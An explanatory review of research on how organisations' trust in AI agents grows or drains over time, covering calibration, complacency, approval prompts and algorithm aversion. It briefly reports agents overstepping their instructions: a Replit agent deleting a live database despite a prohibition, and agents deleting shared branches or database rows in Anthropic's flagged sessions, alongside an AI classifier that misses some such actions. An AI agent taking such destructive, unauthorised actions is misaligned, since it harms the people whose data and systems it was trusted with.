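# How organisations lose or misplace trust in AI agents over time

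## What trust in an AI agent is and how it can be wrong

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and takes actions such as changing a file, sending an email or paying a bill, whereas a chatbot only gives answers. Companies and public bodies now use agents for programming, customer service and office work. They must decide how much an agent may do alone and how much of its work a person should check. Checking everything uses up much of the time the agent was meant to save, but without any checks the organisation is exposed to the agent's mistakes. Most organisations check some of the work, and the amount gradually changes as people see the agent succeed or fail, hear about it from colleagues or get busy.

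Researchers disagree about how trust in AI agents usually drifts. Some expect people to come to trust an agent more than it deserves. Others see people abandoning agents that work well, or think trust often falls because people have learned something true about the agent. Researchers also worry about trust between colleagues once some of them hand their work to agents. Telling these cases apart requires being clear about what trust is and what it should match.

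### Trust and reliance

The usual definition of trust in machines comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar systems. The paper defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and that person could be harmed. Nobody needs to trust a system if its result is certain or its failure would do no harm.

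*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives an older definition, from management research. It describes trust between people at work as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does, in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control it. This willingness carries no risk until someone acts on it. A supervisor can trust an employee for years but takes a risk only when handing over an important account. In the model, people compare their trust with the risk they see and go ahead if the trust is greater. A clerk whose opinion of an agent stays the same may therefore let it pay £50 but not £50,000.

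Reliance is the behaviour of using an agent's output or letting it act. Lee and See put trust in the middle of a chain that runs from beliefs to an attitude, then to an intention, then to an act, and other factors can intervene at every link. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, find that setting it up takes more effort than the job, or feel confident of doing the work better by hand. People can also rely on a system without trusting it. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) point out in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that an employer can require staff to follow a system they distrust. In a recent review of the psychology, *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) found the mismatch in both directions. Some people report trusting an AI system but don't use it, while others call AI untrustworthy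 but change their minds on its advice, though the evidence for the second pattern is thinner.

This makes usage figures hard to interpret. If staff approve 98% of what an agent proposes, they may trust it, or they may have no time to review its proposals. Someone who uses an agent all day and checks every line relies on it heavily. But Mayer and colleagues count monitoring as a sign that a person is not taking the risk, so on their account this person takes little risk on the agent.

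### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See named several ways trust can fail to match an agent. Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the agent can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the agent's capability. It tends to produce misuse, which means relying on automation where it is not good enough. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did this when they failed to step in after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of the agent's capability. It tends to produce disuse, which means rejecting automation where it is good enough, as some paper-mill operators did with their automated controllers.

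Resolution is how strongly trust changes when capability changes. If an agent's success rate climbs from 50% to 99% and a user's opinion of it moves only from "decent" to "fairly good", the user's trust has poor resolution, even though the opinion was presumably accurate at some point during the climb. Specificity is how finely trust distinguishes between an agent's different jobs (functional specificity) and how closely it follows changes from one time or situation to another (temporal specificity).

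A single figure for trust is not enough, because an agent can be more reliable on some tasks than on others. In an invented example, an agent that processes invoices is right 95% of the time on routine ones, which are 80% of the work, and 70% of the time on disputed ones, which are the other 20%. Overall it is right 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 90% of the time. A clerk who trusts it at 90% on every invoice is calibrated on average, but undertrusts it by 5 percentage points on routine invoices and overtrusts it by 20 percentage points on disputed ones.

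The same level of trust can lead to misuse or disuse, depending on how reliable the office requires the agent to be. If the clerk lets the agent pay unchecked wherever it seems at least 85% reliable, every invoice is paid without a check, including disputed ones, which is misuse. If the threshold is 92%, the clerk checks every invoice, including the 800 in every thousand that are routine and meet the standard, which is disuse.

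This lack of specificity also wastes effort. In a thousand invoices, the agent makes 40 mistakes on the routine ones and 60 on the disputed ones. A clerk with time to check 200 invoices would find about 20 mistakes by picking at random and 60 by checking the disputed ones, assuming the clerk spots every mistake, which is optimistic. The agent's overall accuracy of 90% also depends on the mix of work. If disputes rise to half the invoices at year end, it drops to 82.5% although the agent works exactly as before. If the agent's accuracy on disputes instead falls from 70% to 50%, overall accuracy only drops to 86%, which a clerk watching the total could easily put down to chance.

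People seem to only partly separate their trust in an AI agent by task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with one simulated assistant on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures, ten rounds of each. The researchers fixed the assistant's accuracy at 30%, 60% and 90% respectively. In every round, participants chose between answering themselves and letting the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to get the next one right. Those who finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher started the next, unrelated task about 3 points higher. The researchers count any carry-over as an error. That is a strict standard, because the assistant was the same throughout and a new user might sensibly take its performance on one task as a hint about the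 next. In this study, however, the assistant's accuracy on one task was no guide to its accuracy on another.

Within each task, participants also learned slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared them with Bayes' rule, the formula for how far evidence should move a belief. If someone puts the AI's accuracy at *m* and holds that view as firmly as if it came from *n* earlier cases, then the *t*-th result *f* (1 for right, 0 for wrong) should move the estimate by

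(*f* − *m*) / (*n* + *t*).

A clerk who starts with 90% trust, held as firmly as if it were based on ten cases, should lower it by 0.9/11, or about 8 percentage points, if the first case contains a mistake. Participants adjusted their trust by about half as much as the formula prescribes, after both good and bad results. They were paid online volunteers who learned the right answer within seconds. An office clerk may wait weeks to learn whether a payment was correct, or never find out, so trust probably adjusts even more slowly at work.

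Trust was more specific in older experiments on industrial controllers. According to Lee and See, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. A likely reason is that the controllers were visibly separate devices, whereas a general-purpose assistant does everything under one name and in one window.

### The feedback loop

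Trust affects how much people rely on an agent, and their reliance then decides what they get to see of it. Lee and See described this as a closed loop. People rarely use a system they distrust; not using it, they learn little about it, and their trust has small chance to grow. People who trust a system highly may look at it less often, so their trust can go on growing through occasional faults. (Complacency, checking less than the real error rate warrants, has its own long line of experiments.)

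Trust and reliance are more closely linked for systems that act than for systems that only display information. An operator can watch a system that marks possible targets on a screen without following it, and so learn about it without risk. But an operator can see how well a system controls a pump only by letting it control the pump. Lee and See suggested this as one reason why trust doesn't fully recover when a system's reliability improves. By then the operator has switched to manual control and doesn't see the improvement.

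Small differences in early experience can therefore grow into large differences in trust. The invoice agent is right 90% of the time, so by chance about 35% of clerks will see no mistakes in their first ten invoices, and about 26% will see two or more. A clerk who sees several mistakes and goes back to doing everything by hand may still have a low opinion of the agent a year later, based on only those ten invoices. A clerk who sees none may start checking less and miss some of the mistakes that would have corrected that first impression.

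An approval prompt asks a person to allow the agent's next action before it happens. This weakens the loop somewhat, because the clerk can look at a proposed payment without letting it through. The evidence is still lopsided, because often nobody finds out whether a refused payment would have been right, and a wrong payment that the clerk approves may come to light only if a supplier complains.

### What it means for an organisation to trust an agent

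An organisation has no attitude apart from those of its members, so its trust in an agent takes a practical form in its permissions, approval rules and budget for checking. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, sets out one of the more concrete schemes. It separates an agent's action-space, the range of things it may do, from its autonomy, how far it can decide when and how to do them. Permission to read a database but not write to it limits the action-space. Autonomy depends on the agent's instructions and on how closely people are involved. The framework lists four arrangements for human involvement, which the last column below applies to the invoice agent.

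| Arrangement | What the person does | With the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Directs and approves every step | The clerk approves each lookup, entry and payment |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps and can take over at any time | The clerk approves each payment |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or failures | The clerk approves payments above a set amount |
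| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may audit afterwards | The clerk samples last month's payments |

Growing trust would show up as a move down the table. Rules, like clerks, can have good or bad specificity. A limit on the amount is based on the stakes and not the error rate, so it lets a disputed £200 invoice through and holds up a routine £20,000 one. An office could also write its rule by type of invoice, and the rule would then make the distinction the clerk in the example failed to make.

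An organisation may restrict an AI agent for reasons other than low trust. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on delegating tasks to agents, notes that rigorous monitoring of high-consequence work may cost so much that using a human is cheaper. An agent can also gain influence without gaining trust. Yasseri and colleagues imagine an AI system that recommends who should do which job. In one arrangement, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides. In another, the recommendations become default assignments, and employees must justify any departure from them. The system is no more capable in the second arrangement, and nobody need trust it more, but it has far more influence over the work. A staff survey could easily show low trust in an agent with broad permissions, or high trust in one with narrow permissions.

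It also matters who or what people trust. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of research on teams of people and AI, warns that trust in the AI, trust between human teammates, trust in the mixed team and trust in the organisation using the system are different things, and that a measurement of one is not evidence about another. In an ordinary office, trust in the agent, in the colleagues who use it and in the company that supplies it all come up constantly.

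Trust in an agent can also depend on trust in colleagues, because people reuse each other's work. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) uses the term "propagated trust" for cases where other people, tools or agents reuse something an agent made after the original exchange has ended. A programmer who builds on a colleague's code may be relying on an agent without ever having opened it, and needs to know whether the colleague checked the code.

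The supplier also matters because it has motives and can be honest or not. Mayer and colleagues argued that people judge one another on ability, benevolence (whether the other person wishes them well) and integrity (whether the other person keeps to principles they accept). Ability applies easily to software, but the other two are harder to apply. Some philosophers conclude that trusting an AI system is a confusion because it has no goodwill to offer, so people can rely on it, as on a chair, but not trust it. Everett and colleagues reply that people treat AI as something they can trust regardless, and cite participants who found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The philosophers' objection has little bearing on Lee and See's definition, which requires only an attitude in the person. But it helps separate questions about the agent, such as whether it gets disputed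 invoices right, from questions about the supplier, such as whether anyone will admit it when the agent starts getting them wrong.

### How agents differ from older automation

Much of the research on trust in automation studied systems with one narrow job, such as running a pump or warning drivers of congestion. An agent may draft a contract in the morning and update a customer database in the afternoon, so its user has many more functions to keep apart and fewer chances to learn about each. It also acts, which gives the user something else to judge. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, says that when an agent sends an email, the user has to ask both whether the email is correct and whether the agent should have sent one at all.

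Agents are also less consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. They ran every task five times under the same conditions, and agents that could do a task often failed on some of the runs. Many also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing the meaning, though most coped well with technical faults such as a tool timing out. Accuracy rose a good deal over those two years, but reliability improved only a little. The study used 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks, with one software set-up for each kind, so the exact scores may not transfer to a given office.

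Their measure of an agent's consistency on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the probability that it succeeds. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents can both process invoices with 90% accuracy and still differ in consistency. If one gets the same nine invoices in ten right on every run and the tenth wrong on every run, it scores 1. If the other has a 10% chance of failing on any invoice, it scores 0.64. This difference matters for trust because a clerk can learn where the first agent fails and check there, but cannot predict which invoices the second will get wrong. The second agent has only a 59% chance of handling the same invoice correctly five times in a row.

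A success rate also doesn't show how bad the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues report that an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. They add that a 90% success rate may be good enough for an assistant whose work a person checks, but not for an agent working alone if nobody can predict when it will fail. How much trust is appropriate therefore depends partly on whether someone can catch the agent's mistakes before they do harm.

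A supplier can replace the model inside an AI agent without changing the agent's name or interface. What a clerk learned in the spring about how the agent handles disputed invoices may then no longer apply. A pump controller, by contrast, stays the same unless something breaks or an engineer alters it.

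## The view that trust grows beyond what the agent has earned

The argument that overtrust is the main danger starts from a system that works nearly all the time, so nearly every check people make turns out to have been unnecessary. On this view, people can come to overtrust the system without being gullible or lazy.

Suppose a clerk approves an agent's payments. In the first week the clerk opens every invoice and compares it with the proposed payment. Almost all of them match, so the checks start to seem like a waste of time. Other work is waiting, so the clerk opens fewer invoices and glances at the rest, and after a month or two this becomes a habit. The clerk misses most mistakes by glancing, and takes the lack of visible mistakes as a sign that the agent is doing well.

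Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) describe this loop for automated advice in *Misuse of automation*. They also expected an opposite loop, in which a failure lowers trust and people start checking again. Overtrust is therefore most likely where an agent's failures are so rare or so hard to see that the second loop hardly ever starts.

### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking a system less than its real error rate warrants. It is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of looking for information oneself. Automation bias can lead to an omission error, where someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm, or a commission error, where someone follows wrong advice. A clerk who pays a false invoice because the agent proposed it makes a commission error.

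Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias. They found that complacency appears when people are doing several things at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, as happens in much office work. Both experts and beginners showed it, and practice alone didn't remove it. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals. Attention is central to their explanation of both problems. On this account, a person may know that a system can fail and still not be watching when it does, because they are attending to something else.

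The share of people who accept a wrong recommendation varies widely between experiments. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) cites two earlier studies in which 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis from an aid that had worked well until then. Those participants generally hadn't been checking its diagnoses properly, a tendency that was stronger among people who had never seen the aid fail.

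Reichenbach and colleagues tested the loop directly with 88 engineering students, whom they trained to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system in which valves stuck and sensors broke. An automated aid diagnosed each fault and made the repair once the student confirmed, so the student was in much the same position as someone answering an agent's approval prompts. Students could verify a diagnosis by clicking on gauges and graphs. The researchers told them the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that they should always cross-check. Some students then saw five correct diagnoses before a wrong one, and others saw 20. Half of each group had also seen a wrong diagnosis at the very start.

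Among students who had seen no early failure, trust rose as the correct diagnoses accumulated, but checking did not decline significantly. Over two hours they looked at 92.0% of the data they needed, compared with 97.4% for students who had seen an early failure. Nine of the 44 students with no earlier failure accepted the final, wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one. The number of correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference. Among students who had seen no failure, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. The loop would produce the opposite pattern, though the numbers are too small to mean much.

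The experiment supports only part of the argument. Success raised trust, and people who had never seen the aid fail were easier to mislead, but a longer run of success didn't make people check less. Two hours may be too short for a habit to form, especially in students who had just passed a test on the task and had been told to check everything.

People can also check information without absorbing it. Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the data they needed. The other five had opened all of it, but four of them seemed not to have taken it in. In an office, a manager couldn't detect this from a log showing that the clerk had opened every invoice.

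People who see a system fail may become wary only of the function that failed. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, let some of their 24 participants experience missed alarms during training and only told the others that failures might occur. Those who experienced them relied less on the alarm afterwards but were just as complacent about the same system's diagnoses. A clerk who has caught an agent paying the wrong supplier might likewise check supplier names but miss a wrong amount.

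### An imagined trip with a pet-feeding robot

Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, followed trust over a longer period. They asked 110 people to imagine a 28-day safari while a robot fed their beloved cat at home. Each day participants chose between a day trip, which brought jungle pictures and interesting facts, and a dull drive to a village. Only by making the drive could they learn whether the cat had eaten and call for help if the robot had failed. The cat could survive two and a half days without food. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks, then failed on three days in a row in the fourth.

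| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 (failure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean trust, 0 to 10 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Mean control calls in the week | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Participants' trust rose as they checked less often, and most of the rise came in the first week. Given how long the cat could go without food, a check every second day, or 3.5 a week, would have caught any run of missed meals in time. Participants started slightly below that rate and were well below it by the third week, and 64 of the 110 imaginary cats died.

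The participants had rather little evidence for their trust. By the end of the third week, the average participant had made about eight checks, all of them reassuring. But a robot that fails one day in ten would pass eight checks in a row 43% of the time.

Advance warnings had little lasting effect on trust. Before the trip, some participants watched a video of the robot failing to make a meal correctly, and their trust started at 3.5, compared with 6.5 for those who saw it succeed. A week later, the first group was at 6.8 and the second at 7.6. Bad customer reviews lowered trust slightly at the start but made no detectable difference over the next three weeks. If the same holds at work, warning staff about an agent's weaknesses on the first day may have little effect on their trust by the end of the month.

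Ullrich and colleagues suggest several reasons for the pattern. People tend to look for evidence that confirms what they believe, but to learn how reliable a machine is, they would need to try it on tasks at the edge of its ability. The reward for skipping a check is also immediate, while the penalty may never come. Finally, someone who wants to go on safari has a motive to believe that the robot is fine. An employee with a deadline has a similar motive to trust an agent.

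No real cat was at risk, however, and a participant who skipped a check gained only a more entertaining video. Most participants were students or had an academic background, with an average age of about 26, and they found the robot only moderately realistic. They said they had behaved much as they would in reality, which is hard to verify. They may have made fewer calls partly because the drive got more tedious. The researchers acknowledge that the design could seem unfair, since anyone would trust a machine after such a record. They reply that real failures are often rare and unexpected too, so most users only ever have good experiences. The experiment makes the order of events plausible, but its death rate is weak evidence of how many clerks would miss a bad payment.

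### Approving an agent's commands

For AI agents, the most direct evidence comes from approval prompts in programming. Anthropic, which makes the programming agent Claude Code, tested how well people use these prompts and reported the test in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not run anything dangerous. Testers knew the study would evaluate them, but not on which behaviour.

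Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. An automatic check, in which an AI classifier reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. The testers refused only six that the check had let through, so using both would have blocked 943 and let 110 through.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the automatic check's rate stayed level. The overtrust argument predicts this decline, but tiredness could also cause it, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic recorded approvals and not attitudes, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. Testers also let through about five in six dangerous commands even early on, so most of the failure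 was present before a long record of success could have built up trust.

A fall from 17% to 5% would still distort what people learn about an agent. Suppose an agent gets one payment in 50 wrong and never improves. A clerk who catches 17% of its mistakes sees one for about every 294 payments. If the clerk's attention slips and they catch only 5%, they see one for every 1,000 payments. To the clerk, the agent seems to have become more than three times as reliable.

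Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic put the figure at 93% and blamed "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. A high approval rate doesn't prove this on its own, because even a perfect reviewer would approve more than 97% of commands if fewer than 3% deserved refusal. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they can evidently say no. But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, and a routine command gives them less to disagree with. About 62% of users have also at some point bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.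 Automatic approval also increases with experience, though this has more favourable explanations than overtrust.

Harmful commands can look ordinary. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning unused copies of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A programmer who had already approved forty harmless commands that morning could stop the deletion only by noticing that the branches were on the shared server.

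Anthropic published the August results to justify replacing approval prompts with the automatic check as the default for several of its subscription plans. Both the low score for people and the high score for the check supported that decision. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command wrecked the test environment. A developer with years of work at risk might read more carefully, but a developer at work also has deadlines and no evaluator watching, so the test could understate or overstate how carefully developers normally read.

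Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those with the automatic check. However, users chose which mode to work in, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and an AI model graded the severity. According to the earlier post, the automatic check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and Anthropic said that switching to it was "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

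Some independent evidence supports this view. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions under different approval schemes. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overreached. The paper also cites a finding that changes to shared code are accepted faster and with fewer recorded comments when an AI helped write them than when people wrote them alone. This may be because reviewers trust the AI too much or because the changes are simpler.

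Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 31.8% said they paid less attention after an agent had performed reliably several times. One in five approved requests by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests kept looking alike.

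Respondents probably overstated how careful they were. Almost half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, but only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused a plainly dangerous one, although these were different people in different conditions. The survey also relied on volunteers, who may have had stronger opinions about permissions than most people. It does show that people relax more about some requests than others. Of the respondents, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they looked harder at unexpected ones.

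Interviewees also gave reasons for approving that had little to do with trust. One found reading every request exhausting, and another, with three hours left before a deadline, did not intend to read any. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. This weakens the claim that people trust agents too much, but not the warning that harmful commands may get through, since such a command does the same damage whether the person who approved it was confident or worn out. Reminding people that the agent can fail won't help those who already know this and approve requests because they are tired or rushed.

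Sometimes people are willing to check an agent's work but can't. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months. Daily AI use rose from 52.4% to 95.7%, while participants became less confident that they could prove difficult answers correct. On the hardest problem, 47.8% of answers were right, and participants' belief in their answers exceeded their accuracy by about 35 percentage points. This was a pilot study of 21 to 36 people per round using ChatGPT, with no comparison group, so it offers only weak support. Still, many of an agent's mistakes will be harder to spot than a dangerous command displayed on the screen.

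### When a check is worth making

Checking costs time, so checking less is not always a mistake. Whether a check pays depends on how long it takes (*c*), how much an uncaught error costs (*L*), how often the agent errs (*e*) and what share of errors the checker catches (*d*). A check saves *e* × *d* × *L* on average, so it is worth making when

*e* > *c* / (*d* × *L*).

Suppose a check takes 30 seconds and a missed error takes 10 hours, or 36,000 seconds, to fix. Someone who catches every error saves time by checking if the agent errs more than once in 1,200 actions. Someone who catches 13.6% of errors saves time only if the agent errs more than about once in 163 actions. The table applies the same invented times to the catch rates of Anthropic's testers.

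| Share of errors caught | Checking pays if the agent errs more often than |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,200 |
| 17% (testers early in a session) | 1 in 204 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 1 in 163 |
| 5% (testers after 50 or more prompts) | 1 in 60 |

An agent that errs once in 500 actions makes about two errors in 1,000, and the office loses 20 hours to them if nobody checks. Checking every action takes 8 hours 20 minutes. A perfect checker prevents both errors, so the office saves almost 12 hours. A checker who catches 13.6% of errors still lets through enough to lose the office 17.3 hours on average. Checking and missed errors then take 25.6 hours in total, more than the 20 hours lost without checking.

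When the error rate is between one in 1,200 and one in 163, then, careful checking would save money but weak checking loses money. A clerk doing weak checks in that range who feels that they achieve nothing is right about those checks, but the office could still gain if a person or an automated system checked carefully.

The testers who caught 13.6% of errors probably didn't spend 30 seconds on each prompt. If a four-second glance catches the same share, it starts to save time overall at about one error in 1,224 actions, almost exactly the same rate as for the perfect 30-second check. If the agent errs more often than that, the full check saves more time. At one error in 500 actions, it saves a net 42 seconds per action, compared with about six for the glance.

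The severity of an error matters as much as its frequency. If a mistake took 100 hours to repair instead of 10, every threshold in the table would fall tenfold, and even the 13.6% checker should check the work of an agent that errs once in 1,600 actions. It therefore makes sense to look harder at deletions than at other requests, as most of Salerno's respondents say they do, even if deletions go wrong no more often.

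### Moray and Inagaki's objection

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, two human-factors researchers, argued in 2000 that checking less is complacency only if it falls below the optimal level. Someone who divides their attention perfectly will rarely check a reliable system and will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. Given the figures above, a clerk whose agent errs once in 2,000 payments is right not to check at all, even though a 10-hour mistake will eventually get through and make the clerk look careless in hindsight.

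*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* gives the objection some support. The paper calculates how often people in a flight simulation should look at each of several tasks, one of them automated, and applies the result to data from an earlier experiment. Participants with consistently reliable automation monitored it less efficiently, but their monitoring improved over time. If growing trust had been reducing their attention, their monitoring should have got worse.

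One reply is to set the standard before the failure happens, and to measure checking instead of missed failures. Reichenbach and colleagues did this by listing the data that each diagnosis required. Students who had never seen the aid fail left more of the listed data unchecked than the other students did. But the list defines complete verification, which may not be worth the effort. A critic could still say that skipping 8% of the data was sensible.

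Moray and Inagaki could fairly argue that testers should have given very little attention to Anthropic's planted commands, because the machine was disposable and missing a command did the testers no harm. Inattention would be harder to defend if a mistake had consequences, because the prompt had already interrupted the testers and they could see the danger by reading the command. If reading a command takes five seconds and missing a dangerous one wastes 10 hours, reading saves time on average unless fewer than one in 7,200 commands is dangerous.

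A stronger reply is that nobody can find the optimum without knowing the error rate, and weak checking hides it. If an agent errs once in 50 payments and the clerk catches 5% of its mistakes, the clerk sees one mistake in 1,000 payments. If a check takes 30 seconds and a missed mistake wastes 10 hours, careful checking saves on average 24 times as much time as it takes. Judging by the mistakes that come to light, the clerk would estimate 1.2 times. The clerk can therefore weigh the time spent against the time saved rationally and still check far too little. Even a check that finds nothing helps to show how often the agent errs, so a person who is unsure of the error rate should check more than the formula suggests. People who seldom check may also lose the skill to do it in time.

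The optimum also depends on whose time is lost. The clerk spends the 30 seconds, but the office bears most of the 10-hour loss. If only a tenth of that loss falls on the clerk, even one who catches every error has a personal reason to check only when the agent errs more than once in 120 payments, while the office would want checks at one in 1,200. Between those rates, a clerk who doesn't check is behaving sensibly, but the office still has a complacency problem. To find out whether it does, the office needs an estimate of the error rate that doesn't come from the clerk's approvals, such as one from a careful review of a random sample. Anthropic's approval rates and the survey by Salerno and colleagues don't include such an estimate, so they don't show whether programmers now check too little or have merely stopped checking things that were nearly always fine.

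## The view that trust drains away with use

The overtrust argument assumes that people keep using the agent, whereas on the opposite view many of them stop. An organisation adopts a system that does a job better than its staff. The staff use it for some months, notice a few mistakes, and go back to their old way of working. The organisation has then paid for a system that few people use, and its staff make mistakes that the system would have prevented.

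Undertrust may be harder to correct than overtrust. An office that trusts its agent too much can find out through an expensive failure, but an office that has dropped a good agent never sees the invoices the agent would have got right. Lee and See's feedback loop then keeps trust low.

### Expecting a machine to be perfect

One explanation for the rejection is what people expect beforehand. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) showed students slides of terrain and asked whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer. The students initially considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might go wrong.

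Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007) compared trust in people with trust in automation and proposed that people expect a human adviser to be wrong now and then, but expect a machine to be close to perfect. A machine's mistake is therefore more surprising and memorable than the same mistake by a colleague.

How a clerk reacts to an agent's mistake depends on the accuracy the clerk expected. The invoice agent that is right 90% of the time has an 88% chance of making at least one mistake in its first 20 invoices. A clerk who expected 90% accuracy has no reason to be alarmed by a single mistake. But one who expected 99.9% would have put the chance of any mistake in those 20 invoices at 2%, and may well decide that the agent is broken.

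That clerk is right to give up the estimate of 99.9%, but going back to a worse method would do harm. If clerks working by hand get 85% of invoices right, dropping the agent adds 50 mistakes to every thousand invoices. The office may never notice them, because it probably doesn't check the clerks' work the way it checked the agent's.

To support this view, evidence has to show that people end up choosing the worse option. Evidence of a fall in trust, such as a survey, is not enough.

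### Choosing the worse forecaster

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested this in *Algorithm Aversion*, a set of five experiments. In some of them, participants and a statistical model each predicted how well business students would do, based on details in their applications. Participants first saw how the model's forecasts turned out, how a human's turned out, both, or neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on future forecasts by the model or by the human, who was usually the participant.

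Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

No forecaster can predict a student's career exactly, so participants who watched the model saw it miss repeatedly. An agent that files documents or pays bills gets most of its work clearly right, so its users see a much better record. Participants also had to pick one forecaster and stay with it, whereas an office can keep an agent for routine invoices and have staff handle the disputed ones.

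Later research supports part of the finding. Prahl and Van Swol (2017) found that after receiving bad advice, people reduced their use of a computer's advice more than a person's. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), by contrast, participants gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person, but they generally hadn't seen the algorithm fail. Both results fit a pattern in which people start out favourable towards a machine and turn against it when it errs. Logg and colleagues also found that experienced forecasters used the algorithm's advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. This is a concern for organisations because they tend to let experienced staff make the final decision.

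More recent evidence on AI assistants gives less support to the idea that people overreact to mistakes. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants adjusted their estimates too little after both mistakes and successes. However, they were giving a number after each result, not deciding whether to abandon the assistant for good. A small drop in someone's estimate can still lead them to abandon it if they were already close to undecided.

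Control over the result also seems to matter. According to *Why do users trust algorithms?*, a review by Cabiddu, Moi and colleagues (2022), people who are allowed to adjust an algorithm's forecasts are more satisfied with the process, don't lose trust in the algorithm when it makes a mistake and are more willing to keep using it. A clerk has this kind of control when an agent drafts a payment for the clerk to correct, but not when the agent has already sent the money.

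### Which kinds of AI start high and fall

Whether trust declines may also depend on the form the AI takes. Glikson and Woolley (2020) reviewed research on trust in robots, virtual agents such as chatbots, and AI embedded in other products, where users may see no separate character. According to Cabiddu and colleagues' summary of the review, trust in robots starts low and grows with experience, while trust in virtual agents and embedded AI starts high and falls when people find the AI less intelligent than they expected.

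An AI agent at work has no body and usually appears in a chat window or inside software the office already uses. By this classification, trust in it should start high and decline. But the decline in the review came from a gap between expectations and performance, and the review predates current agents, which can do far more than the chatbots of 2020. Expectations have presumably risen too, so it isn't obvious whether the gap is now wider or narrower.

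The trajectories also rest on little direct evidence. Cabiddu and colleagues selected 72 articles from two decades of business and management research, up to the end of 2021. They concluded that most of this work treated trust as the result of a single encounter, and that research on how it changes over time had barely begun. An hour-long experiment that finds that an error lowers trust can't show whether an organisation will still be using the system in three years.

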